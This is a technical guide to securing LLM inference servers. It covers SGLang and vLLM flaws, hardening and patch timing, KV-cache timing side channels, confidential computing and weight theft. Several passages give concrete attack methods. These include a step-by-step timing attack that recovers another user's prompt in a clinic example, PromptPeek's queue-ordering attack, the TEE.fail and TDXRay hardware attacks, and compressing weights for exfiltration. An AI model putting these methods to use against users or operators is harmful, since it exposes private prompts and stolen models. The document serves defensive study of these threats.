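PyTorch has a safer loading mode that accepts only weights and a few simple types, but the server's code can turn it off. One of SGLang's July flaws was in the function that updates a running server's weights from disk. CERT/CC found that this function could fall back to unrestricted loading, which let a malicious file from a Hugging Face repository run code.

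The *safetensors* format avoids this because its files contain nothing to execute. Each file starts with the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is raw numbers. Loading is at least as fast as with pickle. However, some models come only as pickles, and someone has to convert those on an isolated machine with no credentials, because the conversion opens the pickle.

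Repositories can also include Python files that define an unusual model design. The common inference servers run these only if the operator sets an option called trust_remote_code. Operators who leave it off have to wait for the server's developers to support some new models. Those who can't wait should have someone read the code, copy it into the server's own image, and stop the server from downloading newer versions.

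A model with safe weights can still carry an attack in its chat template. GGUF, the file format that Ollama and llama.cpp use, stores weights as plain data but also has a field for the template, which is written in a small language called Jinja2. In April 2026, CERT/CC described how an attacker could use that field against SGLang. The attacker publishes a GGUF model whose template contains Python commands, and the victim loads it. The commands run only when a request reaches SGLang's reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance, because SGLang then fills in the template without restrictions.

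An operator who tested such a model with a few chat prompts would have seen nothing wrong. The flaw affects versions before 0.5.11, according to Wiz. The recommended fix is Jinja2's sandboxed mode, which limits what a template can do. A template that needs a blocked feature will stop working, but ordinary templates only arrange text and shouldn't need any.

### Images and other uploads

A customer usually can't choose the model file, but can often submit an image. In vLLM, an attacker could combine two bugs, tracked together as CVE-2026-22778. An invalid image made vLLM return an error message that contained a memory address. That address made it practical to exploit a buffer overflow in the library that decodes JPEG 2000 images. Version 0.14.1 fixed the problem.

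Image links pose a different risk because the server fetches them from inside the network. Another of SGLang's July flaws allowed any address in the image field, and CERT/CC warned that an attacker could use it to read local files and reach internal services. On many clouds, one of those services provides the machine's credentials.

If an application handles only text, the operator should turn media input off. Otherwise, a separate process with no GPU, keys or access to internal addresses can fetch each image, decode it, and save it in one simple format before passing it to the inference server. An attacker who exploits a decoder bug then gains control of a process that holds very little. This setup adds another service to run and some delay for each image, and it drops support for rare file types.

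### Hardening the server

The easiest step is to turn off unused functions. Attackers could exploit several of SGLang's 2026 flaws only when an optional feature was on, such as media generation or the backup system for *expert-parallel* models, which spread their specialized parts over many GPUs. Other flaws were in administrative web routes. The route that loads *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights that customize a model, had a code-execution flaw in July and a missing permission check in November. The proxy that keeps administrative functions away from applications should block such routes too.

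Turning off adapter loading means that a new adapter requires a restart, and turning off the expert backup is likely to make recovery from a failed machine slower. Operators also need to test whether keys protect each route. CERT/CC reported that an SGLang server with only an administrator key set would reveal its API keys through a status page. With no keys set, strangers could tell the server to send them the model's weights.

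The operator should fix exactly which software and models the server runs. A label such as "latest" can later point to a different container image, so deployment files should name each image by its *digest*, a hash that changes if the image's contents do. They should name each model by an exact revision and the hashes of its files. This *pinning* ensures that every replica runs the same bytes the operator tested. To prove who approved them, the operator's build system signs the digest with a private key, and the cluster refuses to start anything without a valid signature. Someone should test this by trying to deploy an unsigned image and a model with one byte changed, and confirming that both attempts fail.

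Signing doesn't make a malicious model safe, so the checks on file formats, code and templates have to come before the signature. Pinning versions stops automatic security updates, so a patch deadline becomes more important.

Hashing a large model can be slow. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) measured the startup of a model that fills about 120 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs. Loading the weights from disk took about 495 seconds, or roughly 1.9 gigabytes per second. A separate hash check at the same reading speed would nearly double the startup time. It is quicker to check the files once, as they arrive on the machine, and then give the server read-only access to them. If anyone else changes the files, that should trigger a new check.

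The channels between an inference server's workers need their own protection. Workers on one machine can communicate through local sockets, which have no network port. Workers on several machines need a private network that only they can reach, and they should authenticate each message. The operator should check that an unrelated pod can't connect to this network, as for the server itself. In SGLang versions that have the pickle switch, the operator should set it to false and test that the features in use still work.

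Finally, the operator should assume that an attacker will get in anyway, and should leave them little to use. The server should run without administrative rights, with a read-only disk apart from a scratch directory, no Kubernetes token and no cloud credentials. A separate job can download models, so that the server never holds the download token. The server should be able to connect only to the few outside addresses it needs. These limits have almost no effect on the server's speed, but they slow debugging because engineers can't install tools on a running server. A sandbox or virtual machine around the server adds another barrier.

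NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder used a code-execution flaw in SGLang on November 8, 2026 to take over one of the company's inference servers, and from there reached other infrastructure. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users from a system behind a discontinued chat product, and obtained chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an old deployment. Logs exposed the API keys of two customers. The intruder could also have watched requests passing through the server. Better isolation might well have kept the intruder out of the old systems, but it could not have protected those requests.

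### Setting a patch deadline

For a critical flaw that strangers can exploit, vuln.today's *Sglang CVE-2026-3059* (2026) recommends acting within 24 to 48 hours. Operators could not have met that deadline by patching, because the patch for this flaw, one of the two from March, did not arrive until April 8, 27 days after disclosure. The deadline should therefore apply to preventing exploitation by any means, which here meant blocking the port or turning off media generation. The operator can then install the patch once it is released and has passed a short test.

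Attackers may be able to exploit a flaw soon after it is disclosed. CERT/CC's notice on the chat-template flaw links to a public repository named after the exploit, so a working attack may have been available as soon as the flaw was widely known. NEAR AI's break-in came 23 days after the disclosure of SGLang's October 16 flaw. If the intruder used that flaw, a two-day patching deadline would have closed it in time, but a monthly patch cycle might not have. One incident can't show how fast attackers usually are, and no patching deadline protects against a flaw that nobody has disclosed.

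Hiding which server software is running does little to delay an attacker. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) shows that the software can be identified from the model's replies alone. Different programs round numbers slightly differently, which sometimes changes a word in the reply. With randomness in the replies turned off, about 10 prompts were enough to tell reliably which of four inference servers was running. With randomness on, accuracy averaged 76 to 80%, against 25% for guessing. The tests used three small models and assumed that the attacker already knew the model and its system prompt. They identified the program but not its version, so an attacker would still have to try an attack to find out whether the operator had patched the software.

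The number of patches is itself a problem. Notices from CERT/CC, OffSeq and vuln.today list at least 19 SGLang flaws, disclosed on 11 dates between March 12 and November 18, 2026. For this one program, new flaws were disclosed every 25 days on average. AI tools have made flaws much easier to find, and Martin has reported a record number of software patches this year, so the operator's other software is likely to need more attention too.

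No team can treat all of these as emergencies. A reasonable rule is to act within two days on any flaw that lets an unauthenticated caller or an ordinary customer run code through a feature that is switched on. Flaws in features that are off, or on ports that only trusted machines can reach, can wait for a weekly or monthly update. This rule works only if the operator knows which features are on and checks again whenever the configuration changes.

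Restarting servers is a small part of the work of updating them. By LMSYS's figures, a full start of its very large model takes just under nine minutes. Updating 20 replicas one at a time would take about three hours, with 95% of capacity still running. Eleven updates between March and November would have taken each replica offline for about 97 minutes, or 0.03% of the period. Testing takes longer, at 44 hours for those 11 updates if an engineer spends four hours checking each release for changed replies, broken features and slowdowns.

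## Keeping users apart on a shared model server

Closed ports and timely patches keep strangers out of an inference server, but a paying customer with legitimate access may try to read another customer's prompts. The customer can sometimes do this without breaking in, because the server reuses computation across customers' requests and replies slightly sooner when it does.

### What sharing saves

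To generate one token, a GPU must read all of the model's weights from memory. A GPU that reads 1.5 terabytes per second takes about 17 milliseconds to read 13 billion weights of two bytes each. It can use the same read to generate a token for each of 16 customers in barely more time, so a server that handled customers one by one would waste most of its capacity.

Memory limits how many customers fit in a batch. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the KV cache at roughly one megabyte per token, so 50 prompts of 1,000 tokens need about 50 gigabytes. Prompts often begin with the same text. NVIDIA gives the example of a travel assistant whose requests all start with the same 30 tokens of instructions. A token's K and V values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts have identical cache entries up to the first token that differs. *Prefix caching*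 stores these entries once and lets later prompts reuse them. If the 50 prompts shared their first 800 tokens, they would need about 11 gigabytes.

Reuse also shortens the wait for the first token, by up to 73% in earlier work that Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) cite in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*. The gain depends heavily on the prompts. In three public prompt collections, the researchers found reuse rates of 9% to 63% between different users and zero to 31% within one user's own prompts.

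### How a fast reply gives away a prompt

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much less time a cached token takes than an uncached one, for a model with 7 billion weights on an A100 GPU. Processing an uncached token takes about 14 billion operations, or 0.045 milliseconds at full speed. For a cached token, the GPU only loads half a megabyte, which takes 0.00035 milliseconds. The table scales these estimates up to longer text.

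| Text the attacker is testing | Not cached | Cached |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.045 ms | 0.00035 ms |
| One 16-token block, the unit vLLM typically caches | 0.72 ms | 0.006 ms |
| A 2,000-token document | 90 ms | 0.7 ms |

Suppose a clinic's staff use an application that puts a patient's name and condition into a fixed template. An attacker has an account on the same application and knows the template.

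1. A nurse submits the form for a patient with epilepsy. The server processes the prompt and keeps its cache entries.
2. The attacker sends the same template with the patient's name and a guessed condition, asks for only one token of output, and times the reply.
3. The attacker then sends the template with a nonsense word that nobody else would have used, to learn how long a miss takes at that moment.
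4. If the guess comes back about 0.7 milliseconds sooner, and keeps doing so, someone has probably sent that text. The attacker adds it to the known part and starts guessing what comes next.

Repeating the test is awkward because the server has cached the attacker's own guess. To clear it, Song and colleagues sent 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each, which emptied SGLang's cache in about five seconds. That also removes the nurse's entry, so the attacker has to wait for the same text to arrive again. Repeating the test is therefore easy for an application's standing instructions, which accompany every request, but much harder for something a person typed once.

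### What the attacks recovered

Song and colleagues tried to steal the system prompt of a chatbot over a local network. The chatbot ran a 70-billion-parameter model on SGLang. With one timing measurement per token, they correctly identified 88% of cached tokens and mistook 10% of uncached tokens for cached ones. With ten measurements, these rates improved to 99% and 0.3%. They used a smaller model, trained on similar prompts, to guess each next token. The attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy and needed about 111 requests per token.

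That 89% applies to single tokens, and the attack recovered whole prompts far less often. Across the best 100 of 200 sets of instructions, it recovered under 12 tokens on average, and the longest passage it recovered was 81 tokens. The main obstacle was guessing the next token, so an attacker with a better guessing model would recover more.

Wu and colleagues exploited the order of replies instead of measuring their delay. By default, SGLang served the waiting request with the longest cached prefix first. Their attack, PromptPeek, fills the queue with dummy requests and places its guesses among them. A correct guess returns before the later dummies, and a wrong one returns after them. On a 13-billion-parameter model and one A100, the attack succeeded 99% of the time when the attacker knew the template, 98% when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template, and 95% when the attacker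 knew neither. These rates count partial recovery as success. With a known template, 60 requests were enough to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height, so a per-minute request limit would hardly slow the attack.

PromptPeek assumes that the attacker knows the scheduling rule and can run a local model that splits text into the same tokens as the target model. The tests used the target model itself as the local model. Serving requests in order of arrival would remove the signal PromptPeek relies on, but would leave the difference in delay. The attack also needs the victim's entries to stay in memory. Abu Bakar (2026) reports in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* that the attack recovered less of each prompt beyond about 200 simultaneous users. At the rate Wu and colleagues simulated, 200 users together send less than one request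 per second.

If the timing difference is large enough, distance doesn't hide it. Ibrahim and colleagues perfectly separated cached from uncached prefixes over a real long-distance connection, for all four of their small models. The separation held when they simulated random network delays with a standard deviation of up to 100 milliseconds. Their hardware was slow, so a cache hit saved hundreds of milliseconds or more.

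Other customers' traffic interferes more. Abu Bakar measured a vLLM server running an 8-billion-weight model for real users. The average gap between cache hits and misses was 0.78 standard deviations, and it fell to 0.21 when two artificial clients added steady load. A single comparison of a cached and an uncached prompt was correct 79% of the time without the added load and 63% with it. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over nine comparisons would be correct about 98% and 80% of the time, respectively. Load makes the attack slower and less certain, but the attacker can wait for a quiet hour, and Abu Bakar doesn't consider load a defense.

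### Hiding the difference or removing it

An operator could delay cached replies until they take as long as uncached ones. Chu and colleagues object that uncached response times vary a lot, so the delay would have to match the slow ones, which removes most of the speedup users notice from caching. Random delays are no better, because an attacker can average them out over repeated requests. Neither Chu and colleagues nor PrefixWall's developers tested added delay on a running server, so its effect on throughput is unknown.

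Giving each tenant a separate cache removes the timing difference between tenants. In vLLM, a request can include a *cache salt*, a value the server uses when identifying cache entries, so that only requests with the same salt can share them. Without a salt, vLLM shares entries among all users. *PrefixWall* (Pennas and Guarnieri, 2026) reports that vLLM added this option after the timing leak was registered as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-46570. Among hosted services, OpenAI separates caches by organization and Anthropic by workspace.

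The gateway should set the salt from the caller's verified identity and discard any salt the caller supplies. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) derives the salt with a secret key so that one tenant can't work out another's. To test the separation, the operator can send a long, unusual prompt twice as tenant A and then once as tenant B. A's second request should be fast and B's should be slow. If A's second request is also slow, caching is off and the test can't show whether the tenants are separated.

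Chu and colleagues found that giving each user a separate cache, rather than sharing one among all users, increased the time to first token by 2.3 to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one. In long conversations, it increased by 50% on Qwen3-235B and by 118% on DeepSeek-R1, which are much larger models.

Much of this overhead comes from recomputing non-secret text that is the same for everyone. One remedy is to share only the operator's standing instructions and keep the rest of each prompt private. When all users had the same 8,192-token instructions, this was slightly faster than Chu and colleagues' own system, *SafeKV*. A plain salt at the start of a prompt can't do this because it separates everything after it, including those instructions.

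SafeKV decides which cache entries to share by checking them for private content. New entries start out unshared. Pattern rules check the text in the background, followed by a small language model and, in fewer than 8% of cases, the main model. The server shares only entries that pass. This cut the extra wait from 50% to 12% on Qwen3-235B and from 118% to 34% on DeepSeek-R1. Throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times what it was with a separate cache for each user. The attacker failed to tell cache hits from misses in over 94% of trials.

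SafeKV also monitors for probing by dividing the number of users who hit a cache entry by the number of hits. Chu and colleagues say in one passage that a high ratio triggers the alarm and in another that a low ratio does, so anyone who builds this will have to test which works. The classifier can also miss private facts that don't look private, such as Pennas and Guarnieri's example, "I work in the only bakery in the city".

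Their own system, PrefixWall, tracks who uses each cache entry and ignores the meaning of the text. Every entry records its owner. The first time another user reuses a prefix, PrefixWall allows it and flags the point where the two prompts start to differ. After that, other users can reuse the cache up to the flag, but not the owner's entries beyond it. In the clinic example, PrefixWall would place a flag at the end of the template after two nurses submitted forms. The response to an attacker's guess at the condition would then be slow whether the guess was right or wrong.

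PrefixWall stayed within 5 to 10% of full sharing on average, and its checks added 0.007 milliseconds per request. Compared with a separate cache for each user, it gave up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency. The attacker can still succeed by being the first outsider to try a prefix and guessing correctly on the first attempt, which would have exposed about 3% of prompts in the test data. PrefixWall also can't protect a secret in the first block of a prompt. Pennas and Guarnieri recommend a separate cache for each user where no leak is acceptable.

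PrefixWall can switch itself off when the server is busy, on the theory that load hides the signal. This seems unwise, because Abu Bakar found that the signal survived under load and partly recovered at the heaviest load. An operator who chooses PrefixWall should keep it on all the time.

| Defense | Time to first token, against full sharing | Throughput | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | Loses most of caching's gain, which can reach 73% | Not measured | Small differences that show up over many requests |
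| Cache per user | 2–39% longer on Llama 2 models, 50% and 118% on two larger ones | 38–74% of SafeKV's | Nothing between users through this cache |
| SafeKV | 12% and 34% longer on the two larger models | 1.36–2.66 times that of a cache per user | Private text that the classifier misses |
| PrefixWall | Within 5–10% on average | Not measured | A correct first guess, or a secret in the first block |

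Pennas and Guarnieri compared PrefixWall with SafeKV, which they had to rebuild from its description. SafeKV did worse on a single GPU, partly because its classifier had to share that GPU with the main model. It came much closer to PrefixWall when the classifier had its own GPU.

None of these systems covers a *semantic cache*, which stores whole answers and returns them for similar questions. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss takes seconds, so Song and colleagues could tell them apart with 81% accuracy in one try and 95% in five. Such caches often sit in the application or gateway, where a salt on the inference server has no effect, so the operator has to separate them by tenant too.

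### GIFT: checking ownership on the GPU

Separate caches protect users only if the server's code enforces the separation. Ibrahim and colleagues found a flaw in llama.cpp that let one logged-in client restore another tenant's saved conversation, and the attack succeeded in all 200 trials. An intruder who can run code on the server can also break the separation. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on an old version of vLLM in *Here is a GIFT*. They used a code-execution flaw to replace the function that looks up a request's cache blocks with one that always returned the first user's blocks. When two users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves at the same time, the server greeted both as Alice.

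GIFT, a system published in August 2026, is designed for the case where an attacker controls the inference server. It moves control of the GPU from the server to a small monitor program in a separate virtual machine. Users' devices split prompts into tokens and encrypt the tokens with a key that only the user and the monitor hold. The server still schedules and batches requests but handles only encrypted text.

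The monitor tags each stretch of GPU memory, such as a matrix row or a KV cache block, with its owner, which is either one user or the model itself. Before the GPU runs any *kernel* (a small program such as a matrix multiplication), the monitor uses a prepared rule to determine which inputs affect which outputs. If the kernel would combine two users' data, the monitor blocks it. Otherwise it tags the outputs with the owner of the inputs. It also blocks reads of untagged memory and encrypts every result with its owner's key before the server gets it.

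GIFT would have stopped the Alice and Bob attack, because Bob's request would have tried to read blocks tagged as Alice's. An intruder like the one at NEAR AI, who could have watched requests passing through the server, would have seen only encrypted text.

The monitor does its checks on the CPU while the GPU is busy with earlier kernels, so they slow the servers only slightly. On A800 GPUs, throughput fell by up to 4.1% with vLLM and 2.3% with another server, DistServe. At the same latency target, the servers could accept up to 5% fewer requests. GIFT also used up to 1.24 more CPU cores and 130 megabytes of memory. A version with hardware-encrypted execution, for hosts the owner doesn't trust, reduced performance by up to 10.7%.

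These figures may leave out a significant overhead. Each cache block has one owner, so GIFT's rules appear to prevent one user from reusing another's cached prefix, and the optimizations that Shi and colleagues list as enabled don't include prefix caching. An operator who now shares prefixes between users should also expect the overhead of a separate cache for each user.

GIFT doesn't address timing leaks, denial of service or tampered answers. The monitor needs a rule for every kernel, and people still write these rules partly by hand. The library covers 29 families of kernels, so a new model design or a faster attention kernel may have to wait until someone writes a new rule. A gateway that filters or logs prompts would have to do so before they are encrypted. For now GIFT is a research system, and most operators who need protection from a compromised server will have to use separate replicas.

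### Choosing what to share

Sharing everything between users needs no extra capacity. An operator can do this when all users may see each other's prompts, or when the prompts contain nothing private. A team working on the same documents might qualify, but a whole company usually won't, because its personnel department sends prompts that other staff shouldn't see.

Each organization on the server should have its own cache. If access differs within an organization, each department or workspace should have its own. The extra capacity needed for separate caches depends on how much text the tenants have in common. Chu and colleagues' reuse rates allow a rough estimate if we assume that the rates are shares of prompt tokens and that reading prompts takes half of the GPU's time.

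| Prompt collection | Prompt tokens to process, full sharing | With a cache per user | Replicas needed to replace 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn chat | 59% | 69% | 11 |
| ShareGPT conversations | 67% | 93% | 12 |
| Prompts with largely shared text | 37% | 100% | 19 |

A cache per organization loses less than this because colleagues can still reuse each other's entries. If the estimate for an operator's own prompts is closer to the last row, sharing the standing instructions should recover most of the loss. SafeKV or PrefixWall is worth considering only if that isn't enough and the tenants can accept that a few percent of prompts may leak.

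A tenant should have its own replica if exposure of its prompts would cost more than the hardware, since a flaw in a shared server can expose everyone on it. The same goes for a tenant that brings its own model files or needs a risky feature that the operator has turned off for everyone else.

The cost of giving each tenant a separate replica is mostly idle GPUs. Suppose 20 tenants each use 12% of a replica on average. Their combined load would fill 2.4 replicas, so if they share, they need four replicas running at 60% of capacity plus one spare, or five in total. With separate replicas they need 20, or 40 if each tenant has a spare, which is eight times as many as when they share. For a tenant busy enough to keep a replica at 60%, the only extra cost is the spare. A separate replica should have whole GPUs and its own credentials, and it shouldn't use any system that moves KV caches between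 servers if other tenants' replicas also use that system.

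## Protecting weights and prompts when the host cannot be trusted

Many operators use rented GPUs, and whoever runs a rented machine can normally read its memory, even if only one tenant uses it. *Confidential computing* is a set of processor features that keep a program's memory encrypted and hidden from the machine's owner while the program runs. It is meant to protect weights and prompts from the host operator, from an intruder who has taken over the host, and from other tenants. The host operator can still stop the service by switching the machine off.

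### Encrypted memory and attestation

The usual unit of protection is a *confidential virtual machine*, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that is never available to the host's operating system or to the hypervisor, the host program that runs virtual machines.

An inference server also needs a GPU, which the CPU's protection does not cover. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends that protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes this arrangement on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. The system encrypts all traffic over PCIe, which links the CPU to the GPUs, and over NVLink, which links the GPUs to each other. The trusted part consists of the processors, their firmware and all the software in the virtual machine, including the inference server.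 It excludes the host's own software, disks and administrators.

*Remote attestation* gives the owner of the weights evidence that a distant machine really works this way. As the virtual machine starts, the CPU hashes the software being loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU supplies its own signed report. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases its session keys only after these checks succeed.

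An owner can use the same evidence to decide when to hand over the key to encrypted weights:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and uploads only the encrypted file. The key stays in a key service on a machine the owner controls.
2. The confidential virtual machine starts on the rented host and creates a key pair. The private half never leaves protected memory.
3. The key service sends a random number. The virtual machine returns a signed CPU report that covers this number and its public key, together with the GPU's report.
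4. The key service checks the signatures, compares the software and firmware with an approved list, and confirms that the CPU and GPU reports come from the same machine.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

The random number stops the host from replaying an old report, and the public key in the report stops it from intercepting the reply. The owner can test this setup by changing one byte of the software image and confirming that the key service does not release the key. No new replica can start while the key service is down, so the service needs a backup. Every software update changes the hash, so someone has to approve the new hash before the update goes out.

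### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation mainly to protect prompts. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC), announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires a server to use a person's data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards, even in logs. Apple's own staff must never be able to see the data.

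Before sending a request, the phone obtains public keys and attestations for a group of servers and checks the attestations against a public log of approved software. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. Load balancers handle only encrypted data and don't know who sent a request, so an attacker who controls a few servers should find it hard to steer a particular person's requests to them. Apple calls this non-targetability.

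Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build, and its devices send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. Apple therefore can't secretly install a version that records prompts, because devices wouldn't send data to a server running an unlisted version, and researchers could inspect a listed one. Apple also left out remote shells and debugging tools, so its engineers can't log in to a server to diagnose an outage.

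*PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls the design of Apple's Private Cloud Compute "far better than many other existing designs". It adds that Apple can keep its promise to retain no user data only if it uses the servers for inference and not for training, since training on user data would retain some of it.

PCC at first ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. In 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced a version on Google Cloud, with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone shouldn't be enough to pass off a fake server as genuine. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

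### What encryption costs in speed

Apple's announcement gives no performance figures, but two groups have measured how NVIDIA GPUs perform with confidential mode on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one H100 on Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested the newer B200.

| GPUs | Model | Conditions | Throughput lost |
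|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral, 7 billion weights | 10 requests per second | 15% |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion | 5 requests per second | 17% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | Unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Patched SGLang, ten request lengths | 1.2% median, 6.5% worst |
| 1 B200 | Nemotron, 120 billion | Unmodified SGLang, with CPU and GPU work not overlapped | 2–3% |
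| 8 B200s | MiniMax, 229 billion | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 14% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax, 229 billion | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | About 3% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax, 229 billion | 32,768 tokens in, 2,048 out | Too small to measure |

Wang and colleagues give the H100 losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed. Those figures are also the extra capacity an operator would need. The time to first token rose by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one. Testing only at light load would have missed a much larger delay. With 32 requests in progress, the larger model had reached its limit in confidential mode but not in normal mode, and its median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds instead of 2.9.

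The B200 results show that the slowdown from confidential mode depends more on the server's software than on the size of the model. GPU arithmetic runs at almost full speed, but communication between the CPU and GPU is slower. Each time the CPU starts a kernel, the command crosses an encrypted channel and takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a test of vLLM with a 9-billion-parameter model, each decoding step needed about 185 of these commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Throughput fell by a third. Encrypting the data used only 0.5% of CPU time.

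The remedy is to send fewer commands. A *CUDA graph* records a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can start them all with one command. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. SGLang also lost time because confidential mode made the GPU wait while each new token was copied back to the CPU, which normally happens while the GPU works on the next step. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which removed nearly all of the loss. The fix was not yet standard in the common servers in June 2026, so operators should check for it before they buy capacity. Work that fills 10 ordinary replicas would need 11 at a 3% loss and 17 at 39%.

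With several GPUs, encrypted traffic between them becomes the main source of slowdown. This traffic is heaviest while the model reads the prompt, so a long reply lowers the average slowdown per token, but agents often read a long history and return a short tool call. In another test with 256-token replies, where two GPUs split the attention step, the performance loss for MiniMax grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For a different model, which ran without that split, the loss fell from 11% to 2%.

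Large transfers are slow too, at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, so loading 140 gigabytes of weights onto one GPU takes about 14 seconds. This is still quicker than reading them from disk at LMSYS's 1.9 gigabytes per second. The transfer speed matters more when moving KV caches between GPU and CPU memory during a conversation. Confidential mode also blocks the direct path between GPUs and network cards, which makes it harder to run prefill and decode on separate machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and startup take, so anyone who restarts replicas often will have to time both.

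### Attacks on the hardware in 2025 and 2026

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *TEE.fail* by placing a small circuit board, built for under $1,000 with secondhand equipment, between a memory module and its slot. They also controlled the host's operating system and used it to move the data they wanted onto the module they were watching.

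The researchers used the patterns to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestations. They could then sign false reports for any machine. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU work without protection while passing every check. A key service that relied only on those checks would have sent the attacker the key to decrypt the weights.

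Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. A month earlier, other researchers had published Battering RAM, an attack that uses a $50 device. SecurityWeek reported that they confirmed software and firmware updates can't fix it. Intel says an integrity-checking mode on its newer Xeon processors gives additional protection against that kind of attack.

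Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from particular processors in buildings known to be secure. Apple's hardware ledger can serve the same purpose. The owner then has to trust the data center's guards and technicians as well as the chip. That may be reasonable with a large cloud provider, but much less so with a stranger who rents out GPUs.

Other attacks need only control of the host's software. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) recovered prompts from a TDX virtual machine by watching which parts of memory it used. Before a model reads a prompt, the CPU looks up each piece of text in a table of tokens. The host can't read the table's contents, but it can tell which entries the server accesses, and the table's layout is public for common models. GPU encryption doesn't help because the leak happens before the text reaches the GPU.

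The test used llama.cpp and 500 one-sentence questions. The attack recovered 287 of them perfectly from a server running Llama 3.2 and 316 from one running Gemma 3. It also recovered complete credit card details from 79% and 94% of made-up customer profiles. The attacker first needed about six hours to locate the table and would have to repeat this after a restart. The server ran on a single core and handled nothing else, so a busy production server would probably be harder to read.

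In response, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advises developers to prevent the leak through their own software. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known and out of scope for SEV-SNP. Hornetz and colleagues tested a lookup table that produces the same access pattern for every token. It was 53 to 369 times slower than an ordinary table but still took microseconds per token. At 5 microseconds per token, a 2,000-token prompt would take 10 milliseconds. Tokenizing on the user's device, as GIFT does, avoids the lookup on the server. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to protect against side channels, and also applies its publication and no-login rules to the host's software.

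AMD has patched some other flaws. Fabricked let a malicious host read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports without physical access to the hardware. AMD released firmware fixes for three generations of processors, and Tom's Hardware advises customers to ask their cloud provider whether it has installed them. AMD rated another flaw, StackWarp, low severity and told SecurityWeek that server patches had been available since July 2025. A key service should refuse to release keys to machines whose attested firmware predates these fixes.

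### Stealing weights through the network

Encrypted memory doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over the inference server from copying the weights out over the network. A 70-billion-weight model that takes up 140 gigabytes can be copied in about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, or about 31 hours at 10 megabits per second.

A thief can copy model weights out faster by compressing them first. Ordinary compression has to leave the model fast enough to use, but a thief can compress the weights further and repair the damage later with extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-weight model to 1.15 bits per weight. After retraining, its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was 1.6% lower than before. Their results suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might be recoverable at 0.1 bits per weight, but they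 base this on errors in the weights and did not test a restored model.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per weight | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 10 GB | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| 0.1 bits per weight, if it works | 0.9 GB | 7 seconds | 12 minutes |

An *egress limit* caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they broke in. An allowlist of destinations also helps, but a thief can get around it by hiding data in replies to accounts they control.

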